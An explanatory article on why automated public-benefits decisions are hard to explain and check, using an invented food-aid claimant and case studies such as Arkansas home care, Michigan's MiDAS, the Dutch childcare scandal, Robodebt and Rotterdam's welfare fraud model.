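# Explaining AI decisions about public benefits: why model reasoning is hard to check and what trust requires

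## What does it mean to explain an automated benefits decision?

An automated benefits decision is a decision about public support, such as food aid, unemployment pay or disability care, that a government agency makes wholly or partly with software. The software may only add up a household's income, or it may process a claim from the online form to the refusal letter without any official reviewing it. Someone the agency turns down will want to know why. She may be asking what the program did with her data, which rule she failed to meet, or whether the program usually gets such cases right. An agency may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

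### One claim, from application to appeal

Dana Price, an invented claimant (a person who applies for or receives a public benefit), applies for monthly food aid for herself and two children. She fills in an online form and uploads her latest payslip, which shows $850 for two weeks' work in a warehouse. Software is involved from the start. A program chooses which questions she sees, and a chatbot may have advised her on which documents to send.

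The agency then establishes the facts. A caseworker, the official who handles the claim, compares the payslip with the wage records that employers file and writes to Dana if something does not match. A data-matching program can make the comparison instead. Other software can copy the figures off the payslip or flag her claim for closer checking.

The eligibility rule turns the facts into an answer. Suppose that a household of three qualifies if its gross income is no more than 2,000 dollars a month, and that the agency must convert pay received every two weeks to a monthly figure by multiplying by 26 and dividing by 12. Dana's 850 dollars come to about 1,842 dollars a month, so she qualifies.

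The decision itself is to grant or refuse benefits, and the agency is responsible for it whether a caseworker signs it or a program closes the case overnight. The agency then sends the claimant a notice, a letter that explains what it decided, why, and how to appeal. A program can fill in the notice from a template, with a stock paragraph for each reason code. If Dana appeals, a reviewer or judge goes over the facts and the rule again, perhaps using a file that the same software assembled. A wrong pay period recorded during fact-finding can make both the calculation and the decision wrong, then appear in the appeal file as if it were a fact.

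### Rule engines, risk scores and language models

A rule engine is software that applies written eligibility rules as explicit conditions and calculations. For Dana's claim, it multiplies 850 by 26, divides by 12, compares the result with 2,000 and looks up the amount of aid for a household of three. The same inputs give the same output every time, and a programmer can follow each step, but the output can still be wrong. If the programmer wrote the conversion for weekly pay (multiply by 52, divide by 12), the engine calculates Dana's income as 3,683 dollars and refuses her claim, along with many others like it.

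A risk score estimates, from past cases, how likely a claim is to contain error or fraud. Suppose the agency trains a statistical model on claims that its investigators have already checked. The investigators found errors in the claims of many people who, like Dana, had changed address twice and worked irregular hours. The model gives Dana a score of 0.81. The agency sends every claim above 0.75 to an investigator, so it sends hers, although the score is not a finding about her income.

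A language model is an AI system trained on text that reads and writes ordinary language. Dana's employer has sent a letter explaining that her hours fell in March. The model extracts the pay figures from the letter, writes a summary for the caseworker and drafts the notice. An agency can use the model at almost any stage of a decision because it works in ordinary language. A caseworker who asks it for its reasons will get a fluent paragraph, which may or may not describe how it arrived at its output. An agency can also join these systems together. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) includes "agentic" systems, which carry out a sequence of decisions on an operator's behalf, among decision-making systems. In a benefits office, such a system might read the payslip, run the rule engine and send the letter.

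A risk score of this kind is used only to decide whether to look harder at Dana's claim, not whether she qualifies. She can still lose the money if her claim is selected for review. The agency may hold back payment during the review, ask for more documents within ten days, and close the claim when she misses the deadline. Her notice will then give "failure to provide documents" as the reason. That is true and explains the refusal, but it doesn't explain why the agency asked her for documents and didn't ask her neighbour.

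### Explicability

In AI ethics, the demand that somebody be able to answer such questions is called explicability. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *AI4People* after comparing six sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in all, with the four commonly used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's own choices, and justice. The four fitted well, but all six documents also included a call for people to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them, under labels that ranged from "transparency" to "intelligibility". Explicability combines intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

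Floridi and colleagues argue that the other four principles depend on this one, because nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm, or hold its makers accountable for an injustice, without some understanding of why an outcome occurred. They recommend that individuals be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially when something has gone wrong.

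The principle entered European policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), where two of the seven requirements cover it. Under transparency, an organisation should explain its systems and their decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. Under accountability, it should allow audits of its algorithms, data and design, and give people adequate and accessible redress. In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist, so an agency that relies on it evaluates its own systems.

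Using one word for both demands is a problem because an agency can meet one and fail the other. It can name the official responsible for a scoring model that nobody on its staff understands, or publish every line of a rule engine but give the claimant nobody to call. Even meeting both demands would not show that the agency was right to refuse Dana.

### Explanation, justification and validation

The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Transparency and Explainability* distinguishes interpretability, the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did, from justifiability, which requires a team to show that a system's design, use and outcome are all sound. A benefits claim has a legal answer, so it is more useful here to define justification more narrowly, as the facts and the legal rule that entitle an agency to make a decision, whatever process produced it. A faithful explanation describes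 what actually produced the output. Validation means checking, against evidence independent of the system, that it does what it is supposed to do.

Suppose the agency refuses Dana's claim because her income is too high. That refusal can have any one of the three without the other two, depending on what led to it.

Suppose the rule engine contains the weekly-pay error. A developer opens the log and reports that the program took 850 dollars as one week's pay, converted it to 3,683 dollars a month and found this to be above the limit. This explanation is faithful and complete, but it doesn't justify the decision, since Dana's real income is 1,842 dollars a month and the rule entitles her to aid. Nobody has validated the program either, because the agency never ran it on claims whose correct outcome it already knew.

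Suppose Dana also earns 300 dollars a month cleaning offices, which brings her monthly income to about 2,142 dollars and makes the refusal lawful. But the agency refused her by adopting the recommendation of a language model that nobody had tested, and the recommendation depended on a phrase in her employer's letter that has nothing to do with income. An official calculates her income only when she appeals. The calculation justifies the refusal, but it would be false to present it as an explanation of what the software did. This matters because the model may also recommend refusing the next claimant whose employer uses the same phrase, even if that person is eligible.

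Finally, suppose there is no cleaning job and the agency uses a model that learned from past decisions. Before launch, experienced caseworkers decided 1,000 old claims from the files, without seeing the model's output, and agreed with it on 970. That 97 per cent agreement is respectable validation, and it remains true even though the model wrongly refuses Dana's claim. No rule supports the refusal, and nobody can trace how the model reached it. In its advice on reporting performance, the Alan Turing Institute says that a team may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, but should at least be able to assure her that the system ran reliably, securely and robustly in her case. Dana could receive that assurance and still be without food aid.

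Readers can mistake a plausible paragraph in a refusal notice for a faithful account of how the system produced its output, a legal justification for the refusal, and proof that someone has checked the system. Often the paragraph will be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output, and the fact that it is readable is no evidence that it is any of these things.

### Who needs which explanation

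The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote guidance with The Alan Turing Institute for organisations that use AI in decisions about people. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes several types of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons that led to the decision, in non-technical language.
- Responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
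- Data: what data went into the decision, and how.
- Fairness: the steps that keep decisions generally unbiased, and whether this person got equitable treatment.
- Safety and performance: the steps that make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- Impact: how the organisation has considered the system's effects on the individual and on society.

*Explaining AI in practice*, from ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, presents the guidance as good practice rather than a statutory code, so it does not bind anyone by itself. ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

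ICO wrote the six types of explanation with the affected individual in mind. It also says that five factors should shape an explanation, as the law firm RPC noted in *ICO publishes guidance on AI decision making*: the setting, the data, the impact, the urgency and the audience. Other people involved in Dana's claim have different jobs to do, so different types of explanation are useful to them.

| Person | What the person has to do | Types that help most |
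|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Decide whether to appeal, and with what evidence | Rationale, data, responsibility |
| Caseworker | Accept or override the output in one case | Rationale, safety and performance |
| Developer | Find and repair a fault | Rationale in technical terms, data |
| Project manager | Buy, launch, change or stop the system | Safety and performance, impact, responsibility |
| Auditor | Test the system's record over many claims | Fairness, data, safety and performance |
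| Judge | Rule on whether this refusal was lawful | Rationale, data, responsibility |

The same type of explanation takes a different form for each reader. "We treated your two-week payslip as one week's pay" is a good rationale for Dana because it shows her which document to send. The developer needs the line of code and the date someone changed it. A caseworker needs to know how often the system errs on claims with irregular pay, and also needs training. The Alan Turing Institute wants users to learn to avoid both automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the opposite habit of distrusting everything it produces. An auditor can use a comparison the Institute suggests, testing whether a person with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity would have got the same outcome.

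The scheme serves the judge least well. However much detail the legal duty to give reasons requires, a judge has to compare the facts with the rule, and none of the six types of explanation quite provides that comparison. The rationale comes closest, but the ICO and the Institute describe it as mostly concerning the logic of the model. An agency could therefore supply all six types without justifying the refusal.

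ICO's *The principles to follow* also makes the organisation responsible for preparing these answers before anyone asks for them. The organisation should give named people ultimate responsibility for explaining the system and provide a "designated and capable human point of contact" for anyone who wants to contest a decision.

### Where opacity comes from

Any of these people may ask for an explanation and learn nothing. In 2016 Jenna Burrell set out three sources of this opacity, and writers on the subject still start from her list. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's inability to read code, and the way learned models work at scale. Burrell traced the last to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over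 dialogue*, 2025). That is, a model may weigh hundreds of characteristics at once and in combination, and the combinations that change its output need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

When a benefits system is kept secret, the reason is usually that the vendor calls its code a trade secret or that the agency fears claimants who know the criteria will "game" them. Cofone and Strandburg advise against taking either reason at face value. They treat those who build and run such systems as agents of the public who may serve their own interests when nobody can watch them. Secrecy can then hide bias or shoddy work. They also define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that wins someone an outcome she does not deserve, so Dana would not be gaming the system if she learned that she should state her pay period clearly. They propose first disclosing how often the system errs,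 in which direction and for which groups, because these figures give away neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. If the errors fall heavily on one side or one group, there should be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency or vendor would have to rebut.

Lack of technical knowledge keeps some people from checking a decision but not others. A programmer with access to the rule engine could find the weekly-pay error quickly, while Dana and her caseworker could study the same code for a week without finding it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends wider education in computational thinking, and independent experts to advise people affected by algorithms. Of the two, only an expert would be much help to a claimant facing an appeal deadline.

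Even the programmer cannot follow a complex learned model, and the proposed remedies differ. *The Tyranny of Data?* favours replacing such models with ones that people can interpret easily, at a possible loss of accuracy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* is more optimistic about systems built to explain themselves. Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate the problem, since a developer can disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices of even the most inscrutable model. They are right that developers can disclose a lot this way, and it would help an auditor a good deal, but it would tell Dana almost nothing about why she was refused.

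Decisions can also be hard to check because there are too many of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's scheme from single algorithms to the institutions that oversee them, and gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices overwhelm the capacity for review. A benefits agency can likewise have too many files to review, even if each one is legible. It would need more reviewers or fewer cases. Publishing the code would fix a rule engine that was opaque only because of the vendor's contract, but publishing a language model's code would not help Dana's caseworker.

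## Who can explain the system, and what has happened when nobody could?

When Dana phones to ask why the agency refused her claim, the caseworker who answers can see her file and the line "income over limit". Other people each know a different part of how that line got there, and some of them work for an outside company.

### What each person knows

| Person | What the person knows | What the person could tell Dana | What the person could not tell her |
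|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, who maintains the program | The code and the scores on test data | What the program did with her $850, if the log survives | Whether the code matches the law |
| Supplier, who designed and sold it | The design and, for a learned model, the training data | What kinds of information the system can use | Anything about her own file, which the supplier may never see |
| Project manager | The specification and the acceptance tests | What the agency ordered and whether it arrived | How the system reached her result |
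| Lawyer | The eligibility rule | Whether a given income qualifies her | What income the program calculated |
| Caseworker | Her file and the output | What the screen says | Why the screen says it |

Finding the weekly-pay error in Dana's case requires comparing the payslip, the program's log and the rule. The caseworker has the payslip, the developer has the log and the lawyer knows the rule. They may never have spoken to each other, and Dana has a phone number for only one of them. If a learned model produced the refusal, even a meeting of all three might not help, because the developer may not know which parts of her claim affected the model's output.

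de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, mapped a real division of this kind in a Dutch city. Caseworkers there use a rule engine called Avola when they assess whether people qualify for welfare. An outside contractor built it and legal experts check that its rules match the legislation. A product owner at the city commissions and manages the work, while other staff describe the system in a public register of the city's algorithms. The caseworker makes the final decision.

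The city let the researchers read its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before launch but gives no details. The answer to a question about which error metrics the city used was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the contractor may well have a rigorous evaluation procedure, but if so, its results had not reached the people accountable for the system.

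The city also passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, who knows the least about the software. If one faulty rule caused fifty refusals and nobody counted complaints across cases, the refusals would look like separate misunderstandings. This example is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. They also spoke to only eight people, none of them a developer or a caseworker. But a researcher for the ombudsman, whose office takes up residents' disputes with the city, told them that the public register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

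### What an acceptance test leaves out

When asked whether a system is reliable, project managers often point to the acceptance test. Before taking delivery, agency staff run sample claims through the system and compare each output with the one the specification requires. If enough of them match, the agency accepts the system. This is a sensible way to check whether the supplier delivered what the agency ordered, but it is weak evidence about the reasons for the system's decisions.

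One weakness is that the specification can be wrong. Suppose the weekly-pay error was in the specification for Dana's agency, and the developer coded it exactly as written. The tester uses the same specification to work out the expected results for 200 sample claims, including some with two-week payslips, and the system's results match all 200. To catch the error, somebody would have to work out the correct results from the law and the payslips without looking at the specification.

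A system can also get the right answer for a bad reason. The language model described earlier recommended refusing Dana because of a phrase in her employer's letter. If 40 of the 200 sample claims contained that phrase, and all 40 households happened to be over the income limit, the model would refuse all 40 and the tester would mark every one correct. A model that compared income with the limit would get the same score. The agency could tell the two models apart by adding the phrase to the letter in an eligible household's claim and checking whether the recommendation changes. But testers rarely have a reason to include such a claim in an acceptance test, because the specification doesn't mention the phrase.

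### Who uses explanation tools

An agency might hope that developers' software for producing post-hoc explanations would help everyone else understand a system as well as the developers do. Rajiv (2023), in *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, a master's thesis at TU Delft and Wageningen University, examined how far two Dutch public bodies, the transport inspectorate and the immigration service, had got with this. She interviewed five managers, seven data scientists and four domain experts (the officials meant to use the systems). Neither body pays benefits, and thirteen of the sixteen interviewees came from one of them.

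None of the learned models that the interviewees discussed had gone beyond a pilot. One of the two bodies used no explanation methods. The other used SHAP, a technique that divides a model's score into a contribution from each input, and its data scientists had built a dashboard to show the results to officials. The officials could not make sense of its scatter plot, which the data scientists had thought was an obvious inclusion. Hardly anyone used the dashboard regularly. The data scientists had a separate dashboard for themselves but mostly ignored it because running the code was quicker.

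One official, by contrast, said that they didn't understand their car either, but that they did need to know what data the model used because they would have to interpret its output. Another found the existing methods good enough during the pilot, when officials could ask a data scientist where an output came from, but expected this to stop working once the system went live and those contacts became harder to keep up. That worry also applies to a benefits office, where hundreds of caseworkers may use a system that a dozen people understand.

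Nobody gave managers this kind of explanation. One manager thought it was enough to know that the process had been followed and that the right people had looked at the model. But interviewees disagreed about who should decide whether a pilot goes live. A data scientist said it was hard to involve managers and officials in choosing between two kinds of mistake, wrongly flagging people and wrongly missing them. The choice greatly affects how the system works, but the discussion is so technical that others stop paying attention. Rajiv notes that nobody brought up whether a person affected by a decision could contest it.

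Private organisations seem to have had much the same experience. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about thirty people at roughly twenty companies and non-profits about how they used explanations of individual predictions. Engineers were the most common audience, and they used the explanations to debug their models. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers, three served specialists such as loan officers, and none served the people the predictions were about. The deployment closest to a public benefit was a model concerned with access to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and its explanations also went to engineers.

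The interviewees had practical reasons for this. Explanations could leak private data, some took too long to compute, and many did not fit what specialists in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious correlation. An odd explanation alerts an engineer to something that needs fixing, but a claimant who sees it learns that the agency refused her for an odd reason, which an organisation may be reluctant to disclose.

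Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* concludes that explanation tools have mostly served engineers' goals, while the needs of users and of the people affected remain neglected. It relies heavily on Bhatt and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence. Their interviews are several years old and did not cover benefits agencies, but they fit what Rajiv found in government.

### Arkansas: home-care hours

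Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for home care in Arkansas through a scheme called ARChoices. Aides help elderly and disabled people dress, bathe and eat. Until the end of 2015, nurses used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours. On 1 January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours instead, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), which represented people who lost hours.

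An assessor filled in a questionnaire, and the tool used the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours of care. The calculation used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments, from fever to ventilator use, according to Templeton Watch's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), a repost of an article from The Verge. Previously, a nurse could add an hour or two based on a person's circumstances, but under the new system hours changed only when someone moved into another category.

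Knowledge of the tool was scattered, as the table above would suggest. InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, had designed it, and a vendor had turned the design into software for the state. The assessor knew the answers to the questions, and the department sent out the results.

In May 2016 two participants sued. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had been getting 46 hours of care a week, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, used the programme to pay his parents for 56 hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. During the litigation, advocates discovered that the vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reported that the mistake had lowered the hours of hundreds of people, and that participants would have had little opportunity to challenge the algorithm without the lawsuit.

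*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers who fought the case, reports that about 8,000 people were on the programme and roughly 4,000 of them faced cuts. If that figure and The Markup's are both about right, the coding errors explain only a minority of the cuts. In the other cases, the software worked as its designers intended, and the question was whether its categories matched the care people needed, which debugging could not answer.

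The courts ruled against the department over inadequate notice, not over the coding errors. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the department had given participants inadequate notice of the change. In May 2018 a state judge barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules for it, because it had not given the public adequate notice in 2016, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment, because a federal Medicaid official told it that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The state judge held it in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

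According to the lawyer's account, the formula was eventually dropped on the legislature's instructions. The same account says its replacement was technically simpler, but it classified 30 per cent of participants as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that the department agreed that year to change its procedures and pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over cuts to ARChoices. Much of this record comes from the claimants' side, but it suggests that a simpler algorithm is not necessarily better for the people it assesses.

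Arkansas's errors came to light because lawyers obtained evidence about the tool. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that people who never obtained such evidence won only 1 of the 11 cases that had ended, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection, since cases that reach court with evidence in hand are unusual. His coding may widen it further, because he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that probably have better cases to begin with.

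### Michigan: automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud. For nearly two years, the system issued findings of fraud in tens of thousands of cases without any official's involvement.

MiDAS compared the earnings that claimants reported for each week with the earnings that employers reported for each quarter. To do this, it sometimes spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $780 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefit for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $3,900. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden $300 of earnings in every week that she claimed.

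The agency then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. The system could find that she had committed fraud if she didn't reply within ten days, or if she replied and her answers met its criteria. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

No caseworker had made the decision in a fully automated case, so no caseworker could explain it. Private contractors had built the software. The notices told people that they had misled the agency but gave few facts that would help them show otherwise. Claimants' lawyers noticed the same kind of accusation recurring, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that year and later reviewed the old ones.

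People quote two error rates for MiDAS, both from the agency's own review. The first published results covered 22,427 automated fraud findings, of which the agency reversed 20,965, or 93 per cent. The completed review put the error rate at 85 per cent of 40,195 automated findings, or about 34,000 people or cases accused of fraud without good grounds. The final figure is the better one to use. Both rates are shares of automated fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims.

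The review also covered 22,589 findings in which an official had played some part, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. That is much lower than 85 per cent but still terrible. The officials' involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

Michigan repaid about $21 million. In 2022 its Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

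### The Netherlands: scores without reasons

Dutch parents who work can claim part of the cost of childcare. The tax administration pays this benefit in advance and checks the details afterwards. From 2013 it chose which applications to check using a risk score learned from earlier ones. Each month officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand.

Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, reported that these officials got no information about why an application had scored highly. They knew only that it was considered suspicious. An official in that position can easily assume that an ordinary gap in the file, such as a missing signature, caused the high score. The review then appears to confirm the score, although the official would have found similar gaps in many low-scoring files.

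O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the government had presented the system as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective scoring. In his account, its design penalised dual nationality and low income, and the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority was more exact about nationality, finding in 2020 that one indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the tax administration had separately kept records of dual nationality that it did not need.

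O'Sullivan puts too much blame on the statistical model by treating the scandal as a prime example of what happens when such a model pursues a narrow goal. A separate anti-fraud team investigated whole groups of parents who used particular childcare agencies, so many families came under suspicion without the model's risk score. The way the administration applied the law ruined people. Suppose a family received €9,000 for a year in which it should have paid €1,000 towards childcare itself, but it could prove it had paid only €800. Officials would often reclaim the full €9,000, although the €200 gap justified reclaiming far less. Even with a perfectly accurate risk score, that family would have been flagged and the same officials would have handled its case.

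Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. A few lawyers, journalists and members of parliament worked for years to establish what had happened. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Compensation started at €30,000 per family. The people Rajiv interviewed two years later kept bringing up the affair, and one official said management now wanted "to be comforted" about the ethics of new systems.

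### Australia: Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department compared the income people had declared while receiving benefits with the income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference, which sometimes involved jobs from years before. If the person didn't reply or the system rejected the explanation, the department calculated a debt by averaging the income in the tax record.

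The trouble is that Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, while the tax office records income over a longer period, often a full year. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and claims benefit from January to June, the other 13 fortnights of the Australian tax year. He correctly declares that he has no income. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, and

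A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight.

On paper he now has A$1,000 of income in every fortnight that he claimed. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the full payment is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. With no income he is entitled to the full A$550, but an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by half of A$850, which is A$425. Over 13 fortnights the department would claim that it had overpaid him by 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, although he owes nothing.

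The averaged figure of A$1,000 is wrong in all 26 fortnights, because he earned either A$2,000 or nothing in each. Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income is steady all year. People who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have usually just lost or found a job, so the department applied the formula to the group for whom it was least likely to work.

The system was simple enough that a twelve-year-old could check the arithmetic and a call-centre worker could have faithfully explained any debt in two sentences. That explanation would not have justified the debt, because the law required the department to establish what the person had earned in each fortnight. The department could also have tested the method easily by taking a few hundred past claimants whose payslips it already held, averaging their annual income and comparing the results with the payslips.

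Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised in 2014 that raising debts by averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected debts raised by averaging in individual cases. The government did not appeal those decisions to a higher court, where a ruling might have ended the scheme, and kept sending demands to other people.

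Only in November 2019 did the government concede in the Federal Court that one woman's debt had no valid basis. In 2021 the court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

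Robodebt suggests that readable rules are not enough. Its formula was a single division, and none of Burrell's three sources of opacity explains why the scheme was opaque. The opacity was partly organisational. The government's lawyers had already raised a legal objection to the calculation, claimants had the payslips (if they had kept them), and the people who ran the scheme had a target for recovering money. The department left the task of bringing these together to claimants, who could see the arithmetic but had no way of knowing about the objection.

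## Why is it hard to find a valid reason in a risk score?

Robodebt's formula fitted on one line, and anyone with the right payslips could show that its result was wrong. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam looked for welfare fraud with a far more complicated statistical model, which had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. It scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some people only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes and going through the laundry.

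Outsiders almost never see inside such a model. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a reconstruction of this one, after Rotterdam released the code and model file in response to freedom-of-information requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally sent it in the code of a web page of charts. According to a companion story from the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors found that the residents being scored could not even tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

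### How old investigations become a score

Training starts from cases where someone has already recorded the answer. Rotterdam used the records of 12,707 people it had investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), republished from WIRED. Each record contained the 315 inputs and a label, "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The software searched for combinations of inputs that separated the two groups.

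The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and the number of emails sent to the city. Fifty-four of them came from caseworkers' judgements, for example about someone's ability to influence others. The software reduced a comment field to 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so "shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed a fraud model. Another input was a numerical code for the person's language, which was 0 for half the people in the data. The city didn't know what 0 meant.

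Rotterdam used a method called gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Suppose half the people in the records have the label "yes fraud", so everyone starts at 0.50. The software finds that 60 per cent of those who moved house in the past year have the label. It could raise their score by 0.10 at once, but large steps tend to fit accidents in the data, so it adds perhaps 0.01. It then fits a second tree to the errors that remain, which may add a little more for people who both moved and have debts, and so on. (Real software usually does the adding on a different scale and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 at the end.)

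Each of Rotterdam's 500 trees had up to nine questions. The artist's project *rotterdam risk scores*, which lets visitors run the model, shows an imaginary person's path through one tree. She had her first child before age 17.5, has lived at her address for less than 4,550 days, and has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". After a few more conditions, the tree gives her a value of 0.0066.

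The same project prints the conditions from all the trees for one person as a single sentence with well over a hundred clauses, each starting with "because". One condition is that a social worker wrote more than 170.5 words about the person, and another is that the file shows more than 25.5 outgoing phone calls. The sentence ends with a score of 0.6661. It is close to a faithful explanation, since it lists the conditions the model applied, but it is useless to the person who gets it.

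A shorter list of the important inputs, with a fixed weight for each, can't explain the score either. A woman's path through a tree may continue with questions about children and relationships, while a man's continues with questions about language and money, so being male can raise one person's score and lower another's. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th in a list where investigation became likely above 27,000. Changing him to a woman added 4,542 places, two children added 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. The total of 28,717 makes an investigation likely, but none of the four changes is big enough to be the reason by itself.

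### Why a pattern is not a legal ground

Dana's score of 0.81 came partly from her two changes of address. People who move often may well have more errors in their claims, but no rule makes them ineligible for food aid. If 60 per cent of similar claims contained an error, 40 per cent did not, and the score can't show which group hers belongs to, so someone has to read her payslip to find out.

So a score can justify at most a closer look, and even then the law must allow the agency to use the pattern behind it. About twenty of the inputs to Rotterdam's model concerned language. Lighthouse made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone's was good, and ran both through the model. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged in the first copy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high risk by language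 is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam eventually acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. These inputs may well have predicted errors, but that would not have made it lawful to use them.

The "yes fraud" label also covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes. The city itself said that many violations came from a duty to report small changes immediately, through a process that many recipients didn't understand. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on forms, a model trained on this label will give them high "fraud" scores even if they cheat no more than anyone else.

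A reviewer also can't tell from a risk score where in a file to look. Many US states already use predictive models to choose which food-aid cases to review, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). The paper's simulation compared a boosted-tree score, which ranks cases but leaves the reviewer to search each file, with a language model that flags a particular discrepancy, such as a wage entry that doesn't match the payslip. Using the score alone cost about seven times as much as using both. The simulation assumed how accurate the flags would be, so this result is weak evidence about real tools. Still, a reviewer can check a flagged discrepancy against the file, whereas a score such as 0.81 contains no specific claim to check.

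### Labels from people the agency chose to investigate

Training on past investigations causes another problem, because the agency chose whom to investigate. Suppose 20 per cent of both men and women on welfare have an error in their claims. The agency checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 errors. It also checks 1,000 women whom neighbours have reported, and since the neighbours are often right, it finds 500. A model trained on these 2,000 records will give women higher scores, although women make errors no more often than men.

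The developer can test the model by setting some records aside before training, scoring them afterwards and comparing the scores with the labels. This test would not reveal the distortion, because the test records came from the same investigations as the training records. Women do have more errors in those records, so the model passes. There are no labels for people the city never investigated, so nobody can count the errors that the score misses. Once the city uses the score to choose its next investigations, more and more of the new labels will come from people with high scores.

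Something like this probably happened in Rotterdam. The city chose people to investigate through random checks, anonymous tips and themed campaigns, such as checking every man in one postcode, and it trained the model on the results of all three. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age had nearly three times the effect of the next most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

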